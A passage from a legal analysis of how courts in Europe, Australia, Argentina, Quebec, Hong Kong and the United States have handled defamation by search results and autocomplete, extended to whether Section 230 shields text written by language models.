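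SCL's *Internet Libel* describes a claim brought against the BBC after this ruling, over a snippet that Google had taken from a BBC article. The claimant argued that if Google is not liable for its snippets, the BBC must be. The judge refused to hold the publisher of a web page responsible for an allegation that appears only because a snippet took words out of context. Under these two decisions, Tarnbrook Roofing would probably have nobody to sue for libel in England over a snippet that combines two accurate directory entries into a false one.

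### The separate route through data protection

Some people in that position have another option, because European data protection law doesn't depend on who published the words. In *Google Spain* (2014), Mario Costeja González objected that searches for his name led to old newspaper notices about an auction of his property to pay debts. The notices were true, and the newspaper was entitled to keep them online. According to the University of Hamburg's summary, the Court of Justice still held that a search engine is itself responsible for how it processes personal data from other people's pages. Under certain conditions, a person can therefore ask the search company directly to remove a link from the results for their name, and can go to the competent authorities if it refuses.

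On this view, the search company answers for its own conduct, which is collecting scattered pages under somebody's name and so making them far easier to find. The remedy covers only that conduct, so the page stays online and searches for other words may still lead to it. Only human beings have this right, so Tarnbrook's owner could use it for searches on his own name, but the company could not normally use it for searches on "Tarnbrook Roofing".

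Costeja González had not needed to prove that anything was false. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with disputed facts in *TU and RE v Google*, which it summarised in *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022). Two managers of a group of investment companies asked Google to delist articles that criticised the group's investment model, saying the articles were inaccurate. Google replied that it had no way of knowing whether they were.

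The court required the person requesting removal to prove that the information, or at least a part of it that is not minor, is "manifestly inaccurate". They only have to supply evidence that they can reasonably be expected to find, and they don't need to win a case against the website first. If the evidence makes the inaccuracy obvious, the search company must delist the page. It does not have to look for missing evidence itself. If the inaccuracy is not obvious, the company may keep the link, and the person can take the dispute to a regulator or a court. Once the company learns of such proceedings, it must warn users that they are under way.

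This arrangement suits accusations that a document can disprove. Tarnbrook's owner could send Google a clean criminal record and the newspaper report that names the other man. A person accused online of bullying employees has no comparable document and would probably need a judge to decide.

The Court of Justice of the European Union treated thumbnails more severely than links. The managers had also objected to small photographs of themselves that appeared in image results without the articles around them. The court called such a display a particularly significant interference with private life. A search company has to judge how informative the picture is without the context of the original page, considering only the picture and any text shown beside it. The court thus treated the thumbnail as separate from its source, the opposite of the approach Argentina's highest court had taken eight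 years earlier.

Data protection law also softens the English position. The United Kingdom kept these rules after leaving the EU, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *Google must take down search results with manifestly inaccurate personal data* points out that a delisting request can be much quicker and cheaper than suing the website for defamation.

### Germany's threshold of obviousness

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) gave the leading German judgment on ordinary links, BGH (2018), on 27 February 2018. The claimants were a couple who had been insulted on other websites over their alleged role in an internet forum. They complained to Google, which asked for the exact links and removed several. They then sued Google for an order against the remaining links, a filter to catch future ones, the names of the people who wrote the insults, and money.

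In September 2015, the Cologne Regional Court ordered Google to remove a link but refused damages, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. The court thought a filter would take a disproportionate amount of time and effort. An appeals court then dismissed the whole claim, and the Federal Court of Justice agreed.

The court first decided whose content the insults were. In German law, a direct infringer (*unmittelbarer Störer*) is the party whose own conduct causes the violation. Google would be one if the insults were its own content or if it had adopted them as its own, meaning that a reasonable average user would see it as having visibly accepted responsibility for them. The court said that judges should be cautious about finding adoption. Google was not a direct infringer, because other people had put the insults online and its programs had only indexed them automatically.

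The search engine could still have been an indirect infringer, meaning someone who knowingly contributes to a violation they could have prevented. German courts had already held that a host doesn't have to check posts before they appear, but becomes responsible once it knows of a violation. The court applied the same idea to search engines but demanded less of them than of hosts.

A search company usually has no legal relationship with the people who write the pages it lists, so it can't put a complaint to the author and wait for an answer, as a host often can. It also can't easily judge the complaint itself. Unauthorised use of a trade mark or a photograph is at least a sign of illegality, but a harsh statement about a person may be lawful, and the company would have to weigh that person's reputation against free speech to decide. The court, like Wilkinson in Zeran's case, expected companies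 that faced liability in doubtful cases to delete first, which would hide a whole page along with the disputed sentence. *German appeals court says Google doesn't have to check links* (2018) reports that presiding judge Gregor Galke added that checking every link would in practice paralyse the service.

The court therefore held that a search company has to act only after it receives specific notice of a violation that is obvious and clearly recognisable at first glance. The judges' examples were child pornography, calls for violence against people, hate speech, plain abuse, information that has lost all public interest through the passage of time, a final judgment against the author, and obvious confusion of one person with another. The last example fits the forum post about Tarnbrook's owner almost exactly, if he can show who the convicted man really was.

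The couple did not meet the threshold because the language about them, though harsh and damaging, had some connection to a real dispute about the forum and so was not obviously unlawful. The court also refused to order a filter, because Google had no duty to act without notice of an obvious violation. It refused to award money because compensation would be possible only if Google were a direct or indirect infringer. That reasoning implies that a search company that ignored an obvious violation might owe compensation.

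In July 2020, the same court dropped the high threshold for claims under data protection law. It held that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, a search company's duty does not depend on an obvious violation. Judges must weigh all the interests involved on an equal footing. In BGH's *Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2022), the court applied Article 17 of the GDPR and held that the judges in Karlsruhe had to reconsider a convicted murderer's request that Google drop a search result. The 2018 judgment remains important for its account of when third-party content becomes a company's own, and for claims outside data protection law, such as those of a business.

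### Australia changes course

Australian courts were much readier than Eady to call a search engine a publisher. A gunman shot Milorad Trkulja in a Melbourne restaurant in 2004, and Google's image search later displayed his picture among those of gangland figures. Google argued in 2012 that its system was automatic. Justice David Beach of the Supreme Court of Victoria answered that Google had designed the system to produce such results, so a jury could find that it intended to publish them. He compared Google to a newsagent or a library, which publishes what it passes on but has a distributor's defence. The jury accepted that defence for images published up to the date of a letter from Trkulja's lawyers, but not for those published after it, and Trkulja received A$200,000.

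Trkulja sued Google again over later results, including suggested search words. Victoria's Court of Appeal threw out this second claim, but in 2018 Australia's highest court, the High Court, allowed it to proceed, without establishing that Google was liable. The judges said an ordinary user might well take some of the results to mean that he belonged to the Melbourne underworld. They added that deciding whether Google had published the results required evidence about how its search engine works, so a court should not normally settle that question before trial.

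In South Australia, Janice Duffy complained to Google about pages that accused her of stalking psychics, but Google did not remove the results within a reasonable time. In 2015 the state's Supreme Court held Google liable for the snippets, the linked pages and a suggested search, and awarded her A$100,000 plus interest. An appeal failed in 2017. The appeal judges connected a search result with the page behind it in two ways, which Bar News (2023), the journal of the New South Wales barristers, calls "enticement" and "incorporation". A snippet can entice the reader to click for more. It can also incorporate the linked page, just as a note saying "see the attached letter" makes the letter part of the message.

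Courts stretched these ideas furthest in the case of George Defteros, a Melbourne lawyer. Searches for his name led to a 2004 article in The Age newspaper about the city's underworld. In 2016 he asked Google to remove the result, and Google refused. A judge found that the article defamed him and that Google had published it by linking to it, and an appeals court agreed. Nobody suggested that the search result itself was defamatory.

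In *Google LLC v Defteros* (2022), the High Court of Australia reversed that decision. The majority reasoned that the link merely made the article easier to reach, and that Google had taken no part in writing or distributing it. They also rejected enticement on these facts. Mondaq's *Google LLC v Defteros [2022] HCA 27* quotes them as writing that Google does not "direct, entice or encourage the searcher to click" merely by providing a link. Because they found no publication, they didn't need to consider whether Google's refusal to act after notice deprived it of a defence.

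The decision in *Defteros* was narrow. *Google v Defteros*, a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, stresses that the court produced five separate judgments and that the majority's conclusions were limited. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2022), in *Google's defamation liability*, notes that a search company might still be liable if a result encouraged users to click or appeared to endorse the linked page. The case did not cover defamatory snippets. Duffy returned to court over continuing publication, and Black Bay Lawyers report that in 2023 the Supreme Court of South Australia confirmed that search engines can be liable for snippets and links they fail to remove after notice.

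Legislation then removed most of that liability. The Parliamentary Counsel's Committee, which drafts model laws for the Australian states, wrote an exemption for search engines whose role is limited to "providing an automated process for users to generate search results" that identify or link to a web page. Section 10D of the New South Wales act enacts this exemption, which covers both the results and the pages they link to (NSW Legislation, 2023). Michael Sexton, the state's Solicitor-General, told Bar News (2024) that it applies even when the search result itself contains the libel. The exemption therefore goes well beyond *Defteros* and protects the kind of snippet for which Duffy won damages.

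The exemption applies whether or not anyone has complained, so a search engine can leave a libelous result in place indefinitely. Other intermediaries, such as social media companies and forum hosts, receive only a defence, and Bar News explains that they must take reasonable steps to remove or block the material within seven days of a written complaint. Clayton Utz's *Internet intermediary liability for defamatory third-party content in Australia* says the exemption does not cover sponsored results or autocomplete suggestions, where the search company takes money to promote the link or supplies its own words.

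The new rules took effect at different times across Australia. According to Bar News' *A conversation with the New South Wales Solicitor-General*, the country's attorneys-general agreed on a start date of 1 July 2024 for every jurisdiction except South Australia, where Duffy had won. The NSW Government's *Landmark laws to protect people caught up in digital defamation* lists New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory as the first two to bring the rules into force. The Northern Territory was still considering a bill in 2025, as its Legislative Assembly's *Explanatory Statement Defamation Legislation Amendment Bill 2025* shows.

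### Argentina and Quebec

Argentina had no statute on whether search engines were liable for the pages they listed, and its lower courts disagreed. In 2009 a judge in Buenos Aires ordered Google and Yahoo to compensate the singer Virginia Da Cunha because their results connected her with sex websites, but an appeals court reversed the award in 2010. The Supreme Court (Corte Suprema de Justicia de la Nación) first ruled on the issue in *Rodríguez, María Belén c/ Google Inc. s/ daños y perjuicios* (2014).

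María Belén Rodríguez, a model and actress, found that searches for her name led to pornographic sites and that image results showed thumbnails of her photographs without her consent. The trial judge awarded her 100,000 pesos from Google and 20,000 from Yahoo, and ordered them to remove every link between her and such sites. An appeals court dismissed the claim against Yahoo, cancelled the removal order, and reduced Google's payment to 50,000 pesos, for the thumbnails only.

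Rodríguez wanted the Supreme Court to apply strict liability, which makes people who create a risk liable without the victim having to prove fault. The majority refused because liability without fault would damage free expression. They said holding a search engine liable would be like punishing a library because its catalogue had helped someone find a harmful book, a comparison they credited to Eady's case. (Eady had been more cautious, since he thought a catalogue that quoted the harmful passage might well create liability.) They also compared a search engine to a road, whose operator isn't to blame for crimes people commit beside it.

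The majority held that a search company is at fault if it has actual knowledge that a page is unlawful and does not respond diligently. Rodríguez had gone straight to court for interim orders without first complaining privately to the companies, and the appeals court had found no fault in how the companies dealt with the pages she identified. The Supreme Court could not reopen that finding, so she lost on this point.

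The majority also explained what counts as knowledge, though they didn't need to. If the harm is plain from the page itself, a private notice is enough. Their examples include child pornography, incitement to violence, obviously faked pictures and grossly insulting attacks on someone's honour. If the harm is debatable or needs investigation, the victim has to get a court or another competent authority to notify the search company. Germany's examples overlap with these, but the Argentine rule makes it clearer what the victim must do next, which can be expensive. A false statement that Tarnbrook's owner has a conviction might count as debatable just because someone has to look up the court records, and he would then need a judge's order before Google had to act.

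The majority treated thumbnails and snippets as links because both give users an idea of the page and help them decide whether to open it. In its view, the site's owner remains solely responsible for the original. This reasoning is persuasive when the extract is faithful, but it doesn't cover a snippet containing something that isn't on the page. The court also refused to order filters for future results because it regarded them as a form of prior censorship, which is presumptively unconstitutional in Argentina, and Rodríguez had not shown that her case was exceptional. Two of the five justices dissented in part.

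Later decisions have followed this rule. The Corte Suprema de Justicia de la Nación's *Precedente Gimbutas* repeats it for image search. The rule sometimes leads to liability. In a case about two blogs, lower courts had ordered Google to pay damages and remove the sites, according to the Procuración General de la Nación, the federal prosecution service. CIJur, a legal information centre in the province of Buenos Aires, reports that the Supreme Court found that Google had not acted with due diligence after receiving notice.

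Quebec's information technology statute makes a search provider liable if it knows that its service is helping an unlawful activity and does not promptly stop. In *A.B. v Google* (2023), the Quebec Superior Court awarded C$500,000 to a businessman after Google refused to delist a page that falsely called him a convicted child abuser. The award was several times what Trkulja or Duffy received, and Google would have owed nothing in the United States.

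The following table gives the position for unpaid links and snippets.

| Legal system | Is the search engine a publisher? | When does its duty begin? | What must it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | The question does not arise, because it answers for its own processing of personal data | On a request from the person; for false content, when the evidence shows manifest inaccuracy | Remove the link from results for that person's name; warn users of proceedings it knows about |
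| Germany, personality right (2018) | No, unless it adopts the content as its own | On specific notice of an obvious violation | Stop showing the link; no filter |
| England, defamation (2009) | No | Notice created no duty where the company was already trying to block the pages | Nothing under defamation law; data protection law applies separately |
| Australia, before the exemption | Yes for defamatory snippets, according to *Duffy*; no for a bare link since *Defteros* | After notice and a reasonable time | Remove the result |
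| Australia, where the exemption is in force | Exempt from liability either way | No duty under defamation law | Nothing |
| Argentina | No, an intermediary liable only for fault | On private notice if the harm is obvious; otherwise on notice from a court or authority | Block the specific result; no general filter |
| Quebec | An intermediary under a special statute | When it knows that its service is helping an unlawful activity | Promptly stop providing the link |

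## What did courts do when the search engine itself supplied the words?

In nearly all the search cases so far, somebody else had put the harmful words on a web page. But Google can complete "Tarnbrook Roofing" with "fraud" even if no web page contains those words together. Because Google's own software presents the phrase to the reader, autocomplete is the closest thing in the history of search to text written by a language model. Courts disagreed about autocomplete far more than they did about links. *Search engine liability for autocomplete suggestions* (Karapapa and Borghi, 2015) reports more than 25 claims in over ten legal systems. Four had reached a supreme court, one in Germany and three in France, and many others had settled.

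### A record of what people typed

Software designers first used word completion to save keystrokes for people with disabilities. In a search box, the list of suggestions changes with every letter the user adds. According to *Cache-22* (Popyer, 2016), every suggestion is a search that somebody has made. Google has never published its exact method, but popular phrases are more likely to appear, and a surge of interest can add a new one to the list. Google also filters out some terms connected with pornography, violence, hate speech and copyright infringement.

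Google based its defence on this description. Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, sued over suggestions such as "prostitute", in a case that was eventually settled. Google replied that autocomplete merely reflected popular searches (Smith, 2013, *Search Engine Liability for Autocomplete Defamation*). On this view, users chose the words, an algorithm counted them "without any human intervention", as Google put it, and the list shows only that other people have searched for them, which is true even if the rumour behind the searches is false.

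In 2010, a Paris trial court found two weaknesses in this argument. Curious users click on a suggestion they would never have thought of, and their clicks help keep it on the list. Karapapa and Borghi call this a snowball effect. The court also noticed that Yahoo offered completely different suggestions for the same name, so Google's list had to depend partly on Google's choices.

### The German judgment of 14 May 2013

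The fullest answer to Google's argument is the BGH's *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013, VI ZR 269/12). The claimants were a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics through network marketing, and its founder, whom the court called R.S. In May 2010, R.S. found that Google completed his name with "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). He said he had nothing to do with Scientology, nobody had investigated him for fraud, and no search result connected him with either.

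R.S. and the company quickly obtained an interim injunction, and the suggestions disappeared after the order reached Google's German contact. But Google refused to accept the order as final, so the claimants sued for a permanent injunction and their legal costs, and R.S. also sought compensation. Two courts in Cologne dismissed the claim. The second held that an average user would take the suggestions to mean only that other people had typed these words, or that the words appeared somewhere in the linked pages. Since that was true, it said, R.S. had to put up with the suggestions.

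The Federal Court of Justice disagreed about what the suggestions meant, basing its reading on what users expect from autocomplete. Google designs the function to be helpful, because a helpful search engine attracts a larger audience for its advertisers, and users learn from experience that the suggestions often are helpful. They therefore expect the added word to have something to do with the name, or at least think it possible. The court concluded that readers would understand the list to mean that there was a factual connection between R.S. and fraud. The vagueness of "fraud" did not help Google, because even readers with no precise criminal offence in mind would at least think of someone who had taken advantage of others in a morally objectionable way.

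The court then held that the suggestions were Google's own content, because Google's program, not a third party, had evaluated users' behaviour and linked the words. The statutory protections for companies that carry, cache or host other people's information therefore did not apply. WILMAP's *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, a summary from Stanford University, explains that the function creates new data out of users' behaviour. The judges contrasted this with the "merely technical, automatic and passive" role that protects a host under *Google France*.

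Even so, interfering with the personality right is unlawful in Germany only if the injured person's interests outweigh the other side's. Google could cite its freedom to do business and the function's benefit to users. But nobody has to tolerate false statements of fact, and the court assumed for the appeal that R.S. was telling the truth.

At this stage of a case, a newspaper would normally be liable for its statement from the day it appeared. The court instead asked what Google had done wrong. Developing and running the software was a lawful business. The suggestion function was not designed to defame anyone, and a harmful pairing arose only when users searched in a certain way. Google could therefore be at fault only for failing to take adequate precautions, and German law limits liability for such omissions to what a defendant can reasonably do. Checking every suggestion in advance would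 make the service impossible or unreasonably hard to run, though the judges thought a filter might be feasible and necessary in areas such as child pornography. So Google's duty to check began only when it learned of a violation. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the ruling, it then had to prevent further infringements of the same kind.

The court thus separated the question of whose statement it was from the question of whether notice was required. Under the older categories, the first settles the second, because a company is liable for its own statements immediately and for other people's only after notice. Here the statement was Google's own, but notice was still necessary. The court took the duty to check from its case law on companies that host blogs, after holding that Google could not use a host's statutory protection. One can object that if Google's program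 made the statement, it is odd to call Google's fault a mere failure to act. Requiring notice is easier to defend on practical grounds, since Google could not have known what the software would suggest about R.S. but could easily act once he complained.

The duty was also stricter than the one the same court set for ordinary links in 2018, when it required an obvious violation and refused to order a filter. In 2013 the court did not say that the falsehood must be obvious, and it expected Google to stop the suggestion from reappearing. A person therefore had a better claim against Google over words it had supplied itself than over somebody else's insult on a linked page.

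The court only overturned the dismissal and sent the case back to Cologne. Popyer writes that it found Google liable and ordered it to respect the request for removal, but it did neither. The Cologne judges still had to decide whether Google had breached its duty to check and whether R.S. could have compensation. A breach was far from certain because the suggestions had disappeared so soon after the interim order, and German courts grant compensation for such injuries only within narrow limits.

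Other courts adopted the first half of the reasoning. Austria had protected search engines by statute, but its Supreme Court held in OGH (2016) that autocomplete suggestions are the operator's own content, that the operator must answer for the algorithm it developed, and that the protection doesn't apply. In *goFit* (2018), a dispute about business names, the German court relied on the 2013 judgment to hold that a website operator uses a company's name when the site's internal search box completes that name from earlier searches. A Munich court had to distinguish the second half, the need for notice, when it dealt with Google's AI summaries in 2026.

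### Milan and Paris

The Milan court reached opposite results within two years. In March 2011 it ruled against Google in a case where search suggestions paired a man's name with "truffa" (fraud) and "truffatore" (conman). Google argued that it was protected from liability as a host. According to Karapapa and Borghi, the court accepted that Google hosts its users' searches, but held that offering them to other users as suggestions was a separate commercial decision, carried out by software Google had developed. The court ordered Google to filter out the suggestions.

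On 25 March 2013, another claimant asked the same court for an interim order and lost. Google had already removed "conman" and "fraud" from the suggestions for his name, but had kept "sect" and "brainwashing". *Is Google liable for Autocomplete results?* reports that Judge Angela Bernardini treated Google as a caching provider that reproduced the most popular searches and had not structured, organised or influenced them. In her view, a complaint from the victim was not enough to oblige Google to remove unlawful material; it had to do so only when a court or other competent authority asked.

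Two months later, a further Milan order on similar facts went partly against Google. The court called autocomplete "active hosting", a category between passive host and content provider. It then asked whether each pair of words evoked a definite idea. It found that "sect" next to a foundation's name did, because the reader would conclude that the foundation was a sect, but that "sect" next to a private person's name left the connection unclear. On that reasoning, Tarnbrook Roofing might have a better claim than its owner.

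In 2012, a court in Pinerolo, near Turin, ruled for Google, comparing a search suggestion to a question. The court reasoned that someone who asks whether a man is under arrest has not said that he is, unless the question is rhetorical or malicious. It also noted that anyone who ran the suggested search would have seen from the results that the claimant was not under arrest.

In France, claimants did well at first. In May 2009, a commercial court in Paris ruled for the energy supplier Direct Energie, whose name produced "arnaque" (scam) as the first of ten search suggestions. The court thought this created at least a suspicion of dubious business practices, and that removing one suggestion would not disproportionately limit free expression. Appeal judges were less consistent. On 14 December 2011, the Paris Court of Appeal rejected a claim by a convicted man whose name produced "rape" and "Satanist",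 but ruled against Google in a claim by the insurer Lyonnaise de garantie, whose name produced "escroc" (swindler).

France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, ruled for Google in both cases in 2013. In February it accepted that the suggestions about the convicted man were defamatory if read literally, but held that judges assessing Google's intent must consider that the suggestions' function is to help users reach websites about the subject. In June it went further in the insurer's case and held that the automatic display of keywords has no meaning of its own. The fact that Google filters some suggestions did not change the court's view.

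The French and German courts considered the same function but disagreed about how people use it. The French judges pictured someone who uses it to find pages and forms a view only after reading them, while the German judges pictured someone who sees "fraud" next to a name and draws a conclusion before searching. The German account seems more realistic, particularly for a customer who only wanted a roofer's telephone number.

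Litigation also continued after the French rulings. In October 2013, a Paris trial court found Google negligent over suggestions that linked a man and his company with "swindler" and "sect". Google's help page called the searches "related", which led users to trust them, and did not warn them that the suggestions could be flawed. Karapapa and Borghi point out that in copyright disputes, a suggestion that leads people to pirated music may be enough for indirect liability. Google stopped suggesting "megaupload", the name of a file-sharing site, after a 2012 ruling by the Cour de cassation.

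Karapapa and Borghi argue that *Google Spain*, the 2014 judgment on delisting, must apply to suggestions as well as links, because a suggestion can lead users back to information that Google has removed from the results for a name. A private person in Europe could then have a suggestion removed even if it was true and harmless, but companies and public figures would often still need to win the argument about what it meant.

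### Hong Kong, Australia and New Zealand

Albert Yeung, the founder of a Hong Kong entertainment business, sued Google because it suggested the names of triads, the local criminal gangs, when users typed his name. Google Inc. was an American company, so he needed permission to serve his claim abroad, which required him to show a "good arguable case". In August 2014, Justice Marlene Ng found that he had one and let the claim proceed, without deciding whether Google was liable.

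Google argued that it was a passive facilitator. Cheung, in *Defaming by Suggestion*, describes how Ng answered that Google "recombines", "aggregates" and "reconstitutes" what other people have typed into something different. Google had also made 516 improvements to its search service in one year and regularly removed material for legal and other reasons, which suggested that it had some control. Under the strict publication rule that Hong Kong's highest court had adopted, Google did not need to know that the words were defamatory. It only needed to have intentionally helped convey them, and its system had worked as the company intended.

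Ng did not decide whether Google was a primary publisher, like a newspaper, or a secondary one, like a newsagent. Cheung finds neither answer satisfactory. As a primary publisher, Google would be liable even without a complaint and would have to switch autocomplete off. A secondary publisher plays only a subordinate part in passing on other people's words, and Google did more. Cheung prefers the German solution, which she reads as a notice rule for a new kind of company that processes information and is neither wholly active nor wholly passive.

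Janice Duffy's case in South Australia went to a full trial. The AI Incident Database records that Google did not comply when she asked it to remove the suggestion "Janice Duffy Psychic Stalker". She won in 2015 over both the suggestion and the snippets, because Google had received her complaint and had not acted within a reasonable time. The later exemption for search results leaves out autocomplete, so a person in Duffy's position in Sydney could still sue over the suggestion but not over the snippet beneath it.

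Google made the same argument about passivity in New Zealand's *A v Google* (2012), which concerned snippets rather than autocomplete. Ashby (2024), in *Can a Search Engine… [Be Held Liable for Defamation]?*, explains that a medical practitioner lost because he had sued Google New Zealand, which only supported sales and marketing and had no control over search results. Associate Judge Abbott added that it was "reasonably arguable" that a search engine publishes its snippets. Ashby regards both snippets and suggestions as new publications by the search engine, and would hold the company liable if it actually knows of the defamatory words and doesn't remove them within a reasonable time.

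### Why the United States produced no leading case

Popyer found no American decision directly addressing defamation by autocomplete, and describes a general presumption that such a claim would not survive a motion to dismiss. The presumption probably helps to sustain itself, because few people will pay lawyers to bring a claim that is widely expected to fail, and without contested claims there are no appeals.

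In the most promising test case, Guy Hingston, a doctor, sued Google in a federal court in California because typing the beginning of his name brought up "Guy Hingston bankrupt". He had never been bankrupt and said the suggestion had cost him clients, but he withdrew the claim before the court ruled. Karapapa and Borghi doubt that he would have won even without Section 230, because users know that other people may share a name and because he would have had to show that a few words in a search box asserted a fact.

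Whether Section 230 would have protected Google depends on who provides the information in a suggestion. Popyer thinks the users do, since they typed every phrase. She relies on *Jurin v. Google* (2010), in which a California trial court considered a tool that suggested search terms to advertisers and had proposed a company's trademark, Styrotrim, to its competitors. The court called the tool neutral because advertisers could accept or reject its suggestions. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an autocomplete suggestion does its damage as soon as the user reads it, while a suggested search term becomes part of an advertisement only if an advertiser adopts it.

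Popyer concedes that a court could reasonably find Google helps create or develop its suggestions. To avoid this result, she proposes that a company should lose its protection only if it took deliberate steps to encourage unlawful content, a test she adapts from a Supreme Court decision on file-sharing software. If control over an algorithm were enough, she argues, no service that publishes through an algorithm would be safe. This is a serious practical worry, but her test has little basis in the statute, which refers to responsibility for creating or developing the information and doesn't mention motive.

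Smith reaches the opposite conclusion. He considers an argument based on *Roommates.com*, the material contribution case, but thinks its policy consequences make it hard to sustain. He finds a narrower and stronger argument in *Batzel v. Smith* (2003). A handyman had emailed a museum security website, claiming that his employer owned looted paintings. The site's operator distributed the email to subscribers and posted it online, but the handyman said he had never meant it for publication. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 covers third-party information only if a reasonable person in the operator's position would have thought the author provided it for publication online.

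Google would have difficulty meeting this test for autocomplete. Someone who searches for "Tarnbrook Roofing fraud" is asking for information, often in private, and has not offered the phrase to anybody else. Users may therefore have written the words without having "provided" them in the sense the statute requires. Google could reply that people now know their searches feed the suggestions, but people can know this without wanting to publish what they type.

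Karapapa and Borghi take a position between the two. They think Section 230 arguably protects a suggestion that reflects what the search results contain, and that a search engine may have to remove one that objectively points to a false statement. Their approach would have helped R.S., who said that no result connected him with fraud. Cheung does not analyse the statute, but her preference for notice-based liability is hard to reconcile with *Zeran*, which ruled it out for third-party content. No American appeals court has chosen between these views. Chief Judge Garland wrote in 2019 that Section 230 doesn't cover everything a company derives from third-party information, but he was discussing pins on a map rather than search suggestions.

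Google's other likely defence was free speech. Eugene Volokh and the lawyer Donald Falk argued in a 2012 paper written for Google that a search engine exercises editorial judgment, much as a newspaper does, and American courts had already accepted similar arguments about rankings. Section 230 allows a company to edit other people's words, so Google could have used both defences. But when a company argues that a suggestion expresses its own opinion, it becomes harder to attribute the suggestion to its users. In Europe, by contrast, Google won several cases by persuading judges that its suggestions did not express anything.

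### From a suggestion to an answer

In a language model's answer, as in autocomplete, the company's software joins the words, which is the feature that mattered most to the German court. The answer is even less connected to third parties than an autocomplete suggestion is. If Popyer is right about how autocomplete works, at least one person typed each suggested phrase before Google displayed it, whereas a model can write a sentence that no one has written before.

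Most of Google's victories depended on features of autocomplete that a model's answer lacks. A suggestion is only a few words long and usually has no verb, so judges in Pinerolo could call it a question and judges in Paris could say it had no meaning of its own. Neither description fits a model's answer such as "The owner of Tarnbrook Roofing was convicted of fraud in 2019", which is a complete assertion about an identifiable man. Readers also use a suggestion to start a search and may go on to read the results, but they often ask a model a question to avoid reading search results.

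Search suggestions also appear to come from earlier searchers, and the Cologne appeals court relied on this when it found that Google had said nothing untrue. Readers of a chatbot's answer have no such group to blame for a rumour. An AI summary does link to web pages as sources, but a link to a newspaper makes a false sentence more believable even if the newspaper never printed it.

However, autocomplete is easier to correct than a language model. Google can block the word "fraud" after one name and be fairly sure that the suggestion won't return. A model that no longer writes "convicted of fraud" may still tell the next customer that Tarnbrook's owner "served time for cheating homeowners". A duty to prevent further violations after notice was a modest demand in 2013, but it would require much more of a company that runs a language model.

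## Is the text a language model writes third-party content under United States law?

Section 230 protects a search company only for information that somebody else provided. If a language model's answer counts as somebody else's information, the model's operator can leave a false accusation in place after a complaint, as Google could with the pages about Gordon Parker. If the answer is even partly the operator's own, the statute doesn't protect it and the court applies ordinary defamation law. No American appeals court had chosen between these readings by early December 2026. No reported ruling appears to have protected text or images generated by a defendant's own model, and in March 2026 a federal trial judge in California refused to protect such material in a case about scam advertisements.

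The answer probably varies from one sentence of a model's output to the next. The statutory test, whether the company helped to create or develop the information, applies to each statement separately, so a single reply can contain both protected and unprotected statements. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) places models on a spectrum according to their design, from a retrieval search engine, which courts are likely to protect, to a creative engine, which they are unlikely to protect.

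### From quotation to invention

Suppose a customer asks about Tarnbrook Roofing, and the answer quotes the forum member's false post about its owner word for word, with a link. This is close to an ordinary search snippet, because the forum member made the accusation and the company only repeated it. Henderson and colleagues expect courts to treat the answer as a snippet.

Protection becomes doubtful if the selection of words changes their meaning. Henderson and colleagues describe a system that could answer only in quotations. When a user asked what to do during a seizure, it quoted the part of a medical page headed "Do Not Do This" without the heading. The website had written every word, but the system presented its warnings as instructions. Judge Kozinski's hypothetical editor similarly reverses a message's meaning by deleting the word "not". Quotation marks also don't prove that a third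 party wrote the text, because models have invented both quotations and the newspaper articles they cite. A company claiming protection for a quotation would need to identify a real page that contains it.

A model might instead paraphrase the post as "Tarnbrook Roofing belongs to a man with a fraud conviction." The company's software chose those words, and the statute covers "creation" as well as "development". But the harm to Tarnbrook comes from the accusation, which the forum post supplied. Section 230 protects "information" that another person provides, and "information" can mean a claim as easily as its wording. Courts have also allowed changes of form that keep the meaning, as with the locksmiths' map pins.

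A faithful paraphrase therefore has a reasonable claim to protection, although no court seems to have ruled on the question. A small change could defeat that claim, for example if the forum member wrote "I heard the owner was done for fraud" and the model stated the rumour as fact by writing that he "was convicted of fraud".

The AI summary that merges Tarnbrook's website with a newspaper report about Tarnbrook Roof Repairs is harder to defend, because the information from each page was true and the only false element was the connection, which neither page made. The company behind the summary can say that all the information came from third parties and that its software treats every business alike. It can also cite the locksmith case, in which the court protected map pins at locations that no scammer had named. *O'Kroley* doesn't help the company much, since Google had not made the misleading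 connection in that case.

Henderson and colleagues likewise conclude that Section 230 won't protect a false context that a system gives to somebody's words. They add that linking to the source can make matters worse, because the sentence then appears to rest on an authoritative source that doesn't contain it.

A company's claim to immunity is weakest when its chatbot retrieves nothing and states that Tarnbrook's owner went to prison. GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, stated that Lemley had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, perhaps because he has written academic articles about them. Nobody else had provided that information. Chief Judge Garland rejected immunity for made-up addresses in the locksmith case, and it is hard to see why a made-up conviction should receive it. The company would have to trace the accusation to the model's training text or to the user's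 question.

### The arguments against protection

At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that artificial intelligence already "generates poetry, it generates polemics", and that this goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". "And that is not protected," he said (quoted in Henderson et al.). He took the four verbs from Section 230's definition of the software services it covers.

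His next words were "let's assume that's right, okay?", and he then turned to YouTube's recommendations. He was setting up a question for a lawyer, and the court never reached the issue. His remarks are a clue to how one justice might vote on an invented statement. They say less about a faithful summary, which one could fairly call a digest of a page. (Even that argument has a gap, because the definition identifies which services can claim protection, not whose information they are displaying.)

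Chris Cox, who wrote the statute with Ron Wyden, agrees with Gorsuch. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes his 2023 statement that when ChatGPT creates content that someone challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense". A legislator's opinion 27 years later is poor evidence of what Congress intended, but Cox was mostly restating the statute's text. Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, reached the same conclusion on Lawfare, noting that courts had refused the defence to a website that offered its users "pre-populated answers". A language model does more because it also picks the answer.

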